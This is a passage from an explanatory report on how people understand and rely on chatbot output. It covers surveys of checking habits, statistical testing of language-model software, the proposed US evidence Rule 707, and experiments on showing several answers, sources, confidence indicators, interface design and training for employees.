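Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, also asked people whether they check AI output, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable reply, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked. The true rates of checking are probably lower, because people were describing their own habits and the question may have suggested that a responsible person would check.

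People often had sensible reasons for not checking. Some used AI only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks. Others said that checking used up the time they had hoped to save, and one admitted to being lazy. But some thought of chatbots as databases, as described earlier. One respondent never checked because AI tools "provide responses from existing data available on the web", and another trusted AI because it had access to the entire internet. These replies are direct evidence that a mistaken belief about how a chatbot works can discourage checking, although the survey doesn't show how common this reasoning is.

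Experience did not always make people more careful. One respondent used to check answers but had become "more trusting" over time. This is reasonable if the person checked many answers and nearly all were right, but less so if they had only noticed no problems, since unnoticed mistakes look the same as correct answers.

A quarter of respondents compared the output with other sources, such as search results, reputable websites or the pages a chatbot had linked to. About 11% checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit misses errors that are hard to spot. The results from Steyvers and colleagues give a rough idea of how many it misses.

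Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a person's suspicion separates right from wrong with an AUC of 0.59. If suspicion levels for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a person who checks 20% of the right answers will check only about 30% of the wrong ones, finding 6 of the 20 errors. With an AUC of 0.78, like that of GPT-4o's own confidence, the person would find about 12. Choosing which answers to check by their importance avoids relying on suspicion, which is a weak signal of error.

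### How software teams adapt

Programmers have an especially strong reason to expect exact answers, because their tests normally require them. A test of a tax function might supply an income of $50,000 and check for one particular result. If the function returns anything else, the test fails and the programmer looks for a bug.

This approach doesn't work when the program includes a language model. Suppose a team writes 200 tests that each call the model once, and each test has a 99% chance of passing. All 200 will pass in only about 13% of runs (0.99^200), so most runs will include a failure even if the team hasn't introduced a bug. A team that expects exact repetition may conclude that the model is unusable. It may also start ignoring failures, which is worse because it will then miss those caused by real bugs.

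One adaptation is to replace a single pass-or-fail result with a measured success rate. The team collects a set of realistic tasks, runs each several times, and releases a new version only if enough runs succeed. The number of runs matters a great deal:

| Rule for release | Chance that a 90% version passes | Chance that an 80% version passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 18 successes in 20 runs | 68% | 21% |
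| At least 170 successes in 200 runs | about 99% | about 5% |

With 20 runs, the team will block about a third of good versions and release a fifth of bad ones. With 200, both mistakes become uncommon, but the testing costs ten times as much. Teams must also decide what counts as success. They can run generated code to see whether it works, but a customer-service reply has no single correct wording. A person can grade it, or another language model can grade it more cheaply, though that model's grades may also vary and be wrong. Even careful testing can miss a problem if the tasks don't cover what users do. For example, Anthropic's internal tests at first missed the harm from its instruction to keep Claude Code's replies short.

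Teams can also give the model less to decide. In a refund system, the model might read a customer's message and identify the order, while ordinary code looks up the price, checks that the return period has not ended, and issues the payment. The team can test the ordinary code in the traditional way, with one right result for each input. The code can also reject output in the wrong format and run the model again. If the format is right 95% of the time and the attempts are independent, three attempts will all fail about once in 8,000 cases. But the code checks only the format, so a correctly formatted order number can still belong to the wrong order.

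People still have to review the output for the remaining errors, and this works best when they can check a result faster than they could produce it. A programmer can often do this with a small change to a familiar program. A reviewer who faces hundreds of long, fluent changes a day may start approving them because they look right, which is itself a form of overreliance.

Programmers have widely adopted AI tools without trusting them much. In a 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% the year before. Yet 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output, up from 31%, and only 33% trusted it. The most common frustration, named by 66%, was answers that were "almost right, but not quite". The respondents chose to take part, and coding tools have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the figures may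 not describe developers' trust today.

Use of AI tools can rise while trust in them falls, because a programmer who can run the code does not need to trust it beforehand. Some of the decline may also be a correction of trust that was too high, as people who had tried an AI tool on a few easy problems began using it on harder ones.

### US courts and proposed Rule 707

A court can't rerun a trial to test how often a piece of evidence leads to the right verdict, so it has to decide in advance what to admit. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied, including when the expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. The difficulty arises when a non-expert presents the AI's output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin observes that no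 rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

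The rule has not taken effect. After a meeting on May 7, 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported that it did not recommend action "at this time" and would study a revised draft. Most commenters had found the term "machine-generated" too broad, so the new draft refers to artificial intelligence. The draft would also require a party to notify the other side. The party would normally have to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as unbiased validation tests.

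Commenters disagreed about whether courts need the rule. Some thought nobody was yet offering such evidence without an expert and the committee should wait. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that this was already happening, especially in criminal cases. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers, describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the draft rule is necessary.

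The committee met in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes, which a separate draft rule covers, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect, even if the committee revived it. Bellin's abstract states that the proposal "did not survive" public comment. That is true of the original wording, but the committee kept a revised version under study.

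Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. The committee considers the current rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That could equally support Bellin's proposal, since courts usually exclude a person's out-of-court statement when nobody can question the speaker. The proposal would treat AI output like a person's statement for this purpose only, so a judge would not have to decide whether a chatbot believes anything.

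Under the revised Rule 707, the test is whether a system's method is reliable, and the system does not have to produce the same output twice. New York's highest court took a similar approach to the DNA program that uses random steps. Under that standard, different answers from a chatbot would be a reason to ask for its error rate, but consistency alone would not make its answers admissible. The rule would not have governed the Weber trust case, which was in a state court and involved an expert witness.

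### Mistaken belief or reasonable caution?

A person who refuses to use a chatbot may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it well and decided that its errors are too serious. One way to tell is to ask whether correcting the belief would change the decision. Suppose a manager rejects a chatbot because it worded the same refund policy in two ways. If the manager learns that both versions were correct, and that 500 test answers all stated the policy accurately, the objection should disappear. But if the manager objects because 3% of the answers promised refunds the company does not owe, explaining token sampling will not help, because the company would still have to pay those customers or disappoint them.

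A simple calculation shows when checked output is worth using. Let H be the cost of doing a task by hand, C the cost of checking the chatbot's version, and p the chance that it is right. Suppose the check finds every error, a person then redoes the failed tasks, and the chatbot itself costs almost nothing. The expected cost is C + (1 − p)H, which is less than H only if:

C < pH

If a report takes 30 minutes to write and a chatbot gets it right 80% of the time, checking the chatbot's version has to take less than 24 minutes for using it to save time. Summaries of long documents can fail to save time, because a reader may have to read the whole document to find out what the summary left out. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said that having to check "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

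Skipping the check is worthwhile only when the expected damage is smaller than the cost of checking. Bank (2025) recounts in *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence* that the court in *Mata v. Avianca*, the case with invented citations, fined two lawyers $5,000. Suppose 5% of unchecked filings contain an invented case, and each one leads to a fine of that size. The expected fine is then $250 per filing, while half an hour of checking at $300 an hour would cost $150. The two lawyers also had to notify their client and every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. A law firm that requires its staff to open every cited case is therefore not showing algorithm aversion, even if it believes that the chatbot is usually right.

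Two people who agree on how often a chatbot makes mistakes can both be right to treat its answers differently if one of them is liable for the results. Among Kelley and colleagues' respondents, one always checked the answers because "I am responsible for the results", and another because company policy required it. A student who asks a chatbot pub-quiz questions loses very little if an answer is wrong.

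## What helps people form a more accurate picture?

A remedy can change what people think of a chatbot without helping them use it better. Microsoft (2024) advises designers to aim for appropriate reliance, which means that users accept an AI's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones. A warning that makes people equally suspicious of every answer does not achieve this, because they will reject correct answers along with incorrect ones.

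Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a warning label leads people to reject three more of the ten wrong answers but also nine more of the 90 right ones. The label does more good than harm only if acting on a wrong answer is more than three times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is probably true of a drug dose but not of a film recommendation.

### Showing more than one answer

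In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people see several answers to the same question. They asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave each person one, two or three passages that ChatGPT had generated and the researchers had edited. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. Participants answered three questions about the content, without looking anything up, and rated the AI's ability on a seven-point scale.

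When the passages disagreed, people rated the AI's ability lower, but their average comprehension scores were about the same as those of people whose passages agreed. The scores also depended heavily on how many of the passages were correct. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, disagreement was associated with better comprehension. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". With three passages, some people seem to have chosen the most common answer instead, including one who felt confident because Germany had come up twice.

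Lee and colleagues also recorded how often people gave up their own first answer for the one that all or most of the passages supported. Their counts add up as follows:

| | No disagreement | Two passages against one |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right and the person had been wrong | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 27 of 38 switched (71%) |
| The AI was wrong and the person had been right | 18 of 19 switched (95%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

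Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, but by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. The numbers are small, especially in the second row, so they only tentatively suggest that people became more independent without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Disagreement between answers may help people more in ordinary use than in the experiment, where the researchers decided who saw it. In ordinary use, it is more common on questions the model finds hard. Suppose a chatbot has a 98% chance of being right on four yes-or-no questions out of five, and a 50% chance on the fifth. A single answer will be wrong about 12% of the time. If somebody asks twice in new chats and gets the same answer, it will be wrong about 6% of the time. If the two answers differ, one of them must be wrong, so the person knows to look elsewhere. A deterministic mode would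 remove this clue by repeating the same answer.

Repeating the question can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Reading two answers also takes longer than reading one, usually for little benefit. When Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers, the most common difference was that one answer paraphrased the other.

The researchers also resampled their data to estimate the effects for models with accuracies from 50% to 98%. Reading two passages improved comprehension at every level. Reading three reduced it, though the reduction disappeared as accuracy approached 100%. Three passages also lowered people's opinion of the AI even when it was nearly always right, so Lee and colleagues warn that people might not rely on a very capable model. These results come from one question about Nobel prizes, and the preference for two passages over three may not hold for other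 tasks.

### Adding explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured decisions more directly. They gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers recorded how often people's final answer matched Theta's:

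| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone led people to rely on Theta more appropriately, accepting more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

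Even so, people with sources accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. They opened a source for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had any. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it. Another 29 wrote that they had departed from its answer when it gave no sources, which could also lead them to reject correct answers. The sources in the experiment were real and relevant, which is not always true of the links in a chatbot's answer.

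People's opinions were a poor guide to whether a feature had helped them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification for a wrong answer at 2.81 with neither feature and 5.51 with an explanation. Their confidence after seeing a wrong answer rose from 4.92 with neither feature to 5.61 with both. Explanations alone made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but a company that tested these features only by asking users how satisfied they were would probably have adopted explanations.

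The best choice also depends on how often the model is right. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, sources alone would give people the most correct final answers when the model was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that level, sources and an explanation together would do better. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people shown both would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who accepted every answer. These figures are only illustrative, because people would presumably adapt to a better model, but they show that rejecting right answers can become a larger problem than accepting wrong ones as models improve.

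Some explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't added these themselves, so something else about those three questions might explain the effect. Contradictions within one answer are also easier to use than differences between repeated answers, because the reader doesn't have to ask again.

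A chatbot can instead present arguments for both sides. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, 2024) reports that such explanations reduced overreliance on the model when people were checking facts, but did not significantly outperform a search engine. Adding the model's explanations to search results was no better than showing the search results alone. For a factual question, reading a good source may therefore be more useful than reading more text from the model.

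### Stating how sure the model is

Opening sources takes time, so designers have also tried telling people how confident the model is. This could narrow the gap, described earlier, between a model's own confidence and the confidence of people who read its explanations. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) found that statements of uncertainty affected both trust and reliance, but that people were highly sensitive to their wording, according to a summary in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026).

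Warren and colleagues tested several ways of showing a chatbot's confidence or sources on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person looked for at least 30 seconds at a screenshot of one conversation, in which the chatbot gave a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The screenshot had either no indicator, a confidence label, a confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

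The confidence indicators had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. On a scale where 5 meant completely accurate, people rated answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence one at 3.62. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a drug dose five times too high. People rated medical answers lower than the others, whatever the indicator.

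The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so people could not have used the indicators to tell which answers were right. The experiment therefore measured how much people respond to an indicator, not how much a reliable one would help them. The researchers also asked for opinions rather than decisions, and people who rate an answer about a dose as slightly less accurate may still be just as willing to take that dose.

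After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences between the designs disappeared. Trust on the five-point scale rose by about 0.45 points on average for right answers and fell by about 1.4 for wrong ones. Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell especially sharply when a wrong answer came with high confidence. They suggest that designers should prefer cautious indicators. But if a chatbot puts a low-confidence label on most of its answers, including the right ones, people will probably learn to ignore the label.

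A percentage can also mean different things to different people. In eight interviews, Warren and colleagues found that some people took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer. These readings lead to different decisions. If an answer contains 20 statements and "85%" means the share that are accurate, three of them are wrong. If it means the probability that the whole answer is right, there may be no mistakes. Someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked its answer may see no reason to check it themselves.

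Designers can instead mark the words or statements that are uncertain, so people know what to check. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such highlighting reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

### Changing the interface

Designers could also change how human a chatbot looks. Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that chat apps borrow their layout from messaging between friends. The user and the software take turns, blinking dots suggest thought, and text appears gradually, as if somebody were speaking. In January 2026, Claude's reminder that it was an AI and could make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on the screen.

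Earlier attempts to make chatbots seem less human often focused on the language and left the idea of a conversation partner in place, according to So and colleagues. In the six-country experiment described earlier, human-like features made the chatbot seem only slightly more human and not significantly more competent, so removing them may do little on its own to change how much people trust the answers.

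As alternatives, So and colleagues propose designs that either play down human features or exaggerate them until they feel strange. One example is a boombox with a built-in language model that generates music to match a user's dancing. Another is a mechanical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder, based on the criticism that language models imitate language without understanding it. They also suggest replacing the blinking dots with animations of what the model is doing, and showing the data, human labour and energy behind an answer.

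These are ideas for discussion, not results. Some might change people's beliefs without improving their decisions. Knowing how much electricity an answer took may give people a good reason to use a chatbot less, but it doesn't help them decide whether the answer is right. The parrot could replace one mistaken picture with another, since it suggests that a model only repeats its training text. An interface could address variation more directly by showing, for example, that two of five runs reached a different conclusion.

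Lee and colleagues relate their experiment to a 2024 design principle from Weisz and colleagues of planning for variability by working with several outputs instead of treating one as the result. This suits a task such as choosing a slogan, where the user wants options. For a tax question, the user wants one right answer, so several outputs are useful mainly as a warning that an answer may be wrong.

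In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that chat apps hide variation from lawyers and judges by showing one final answer from one model. Their main example is Judge Newsom's first opinion on chatbots, in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, from May 2024, a few months before the *Deleon* case. He asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" to help decide whether it covered an in-ground trampoline. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published the opinion. Nielsen and colleagues reran the prompts and found that the change of model affected both the wording of the answers and which way they leaned.

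Nielsen and colleagues recommend ChainForge, a free research tool that sends many versions of a prompt to several models, repeats each one as often as the user wants, and saves the prompts and answers in a dated file. Without it, Newsom would have had to open a new chat for each repetition and copy the results into his appendix by hand. They suggest that he might have collected more answers, and noticed the problem sooner, if this had been less work.

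This is plausible, and a saved file would make such an experiment easier for others to check. But the example doesn't show that judges would reach better decisions with the tool, and Nielsen and colleagues design interfaces of this kind themselves. A judge who gets 100 matching answers might also trust them too much, since they could all share one error, as the Copilot figures in the Weber case seem to have done. Nielsen and colleagues also warn that judges may turn to a chatbot mainly in hard cases, where it may be more likely to fail. A better interface could reveal disagreement among the answers in such a case, but the judge would still have to resolve it.

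### Training at Gap Inc.

Companies can also try to change employees' mental models through training. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* with 388 employees of Gap Inc., a large US retailer. They contrast seeing generative AI as a deterministic tool that should give reliable, consistent output with seeing it as a collaborator whose output varies and serves as a starting point.

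In the morning, half of the employees received ordinary training on Microsoft Copilot's features and how to write prompts. In the afternoon, the other half learned to think of AI as a "thought partner", like a "smart intern", instead of a search engine. They also practised giving it context and asking follow-up questions. Everyone then used Copilot to write a response to three concerns about AI at the company: privacy, jobs and energy use. A language model graded the documents out of 20.

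| | Ordinary training | Thought-partner training |
|---|---|---|
| Employees assigned | 194 | 194 |
| Documents submitted | 123 | 87 |
| Average score | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores | 76 | 67 |
| Perfect scores, as a share of documents | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect scores, as a share of employees assigned | 39% | 35% |

The planned measure was the average score, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). About 68% of all documents got the maximum score, which left little room to detect an improvement. After seeing this, the researchers compared the shares of perfect scores, which were 62% and 77% (p = 0.02).

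That result is weak because so many people dropped out. More than half of the thought-partner group submitted nothing, compared with 37% of the other group. If the less able or less motivated employees left, the remaining documents would look better even if the training had no effect. As the last row shows, the thought-partner group produced fewer perfect documents per employee assigned. Farach and colleagues calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out, the effect on perfect scores could be anywhere from a 10-point fall to a 31-point rise.

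The two groups also worked at different times of day and had different experiences beforehand. Earlier in their session, pairs in the thought-partner group had to meet online, talk through a plan and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Many pairs could not connect or did not follow this procedure, and 27% produced no document, compared with 4% of pairs who worked as they liked. Tiredness or frustration from this task may explain some of the later dropout.

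Another problem is that the language model graded the individual documents higher than human graders did, giving them an average of 17.3 compared with 11.8. It also tended to give longer documents higher scores, and adjusting for length reduced the already insignificant difference in average scores from 0.77 points to 0.21.

It is unclear whether the training changed the belief it was aimed at. Agreement with statements about AI as a thought partner rose by 0.24 points in the thought-partner group and 0.08 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Agreement with statements about exploring and experimenting with AI rose significantly more in the thought-partner group. But that group had started this part of the day with lower ratings, probably because of the difficult joint task, and the effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for those lower ratings.

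Even if the training did improve the documents, practice with follow-up questions might be the reason, rather than the new picture of AI. The experiment also did not measure whether people expected answers to vary or noticed Copilot's mistakes.

Comparing a chatbot to an intern is useful because people expect to give an intern background information, ask for a second draft and check the work. But they also expect an intern to learn from corrections, remember last week's instructions and know why they made a mistake, and they can't count on a chatbot to do any of these. The MIT study described earlier found that descriptions can change how people see an AI, so a trainer who uses the comparison should also explain where it fails.

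### Teaching people how the system works

Training could explain the technology instead of comparing it to a human. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, expected this kind of training to make people better at supervising an AI writing assistant. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use one, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the system generates and filters its suggestions. Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with the assistant, which offered up to five suggestions at a time. The researchers had put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

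People who watched the longer video did better on questions about how the system worked and found it easier to use. But they accepted more of the faulty suggestions, and their letters contained more errors for their length, according to the grammar checker Grammarly. The two groups asked for, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates overall, and their letters did not differ significantly in relevance, clarity or tone.

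Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much. This would fit Dzindolet and colleagues' earlier finding about explaining an automated detector's errors. Participants in both groups of the writing study noticed errors in the suggestions, so the problem was not that they thought the assistant was perfect.

The study is too small to be conclusive. A pilot with eight people found the opposite. Of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned how the system worked, 11% were faulty, compared with 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main study, 42% of the people who watched the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers found no sign that this difference explained which faulty suggestions people accepted, but with 24 people in each group they could easily have missed it. The longer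 video may also have tired people or held their attention less well.

Another possible explanation is that the video taught people where suggestions come from and how to steer them, but its list of topics did not include finding mistakes. After a lesson on why answers vary, people might likewise learn that a chatbot samples its tokens, pass a test on it, and still accept the first answer they get. To test such a lesson, researchers would need to give people a mixture of right and wrong answers some weeks later and count how many of each they accept.
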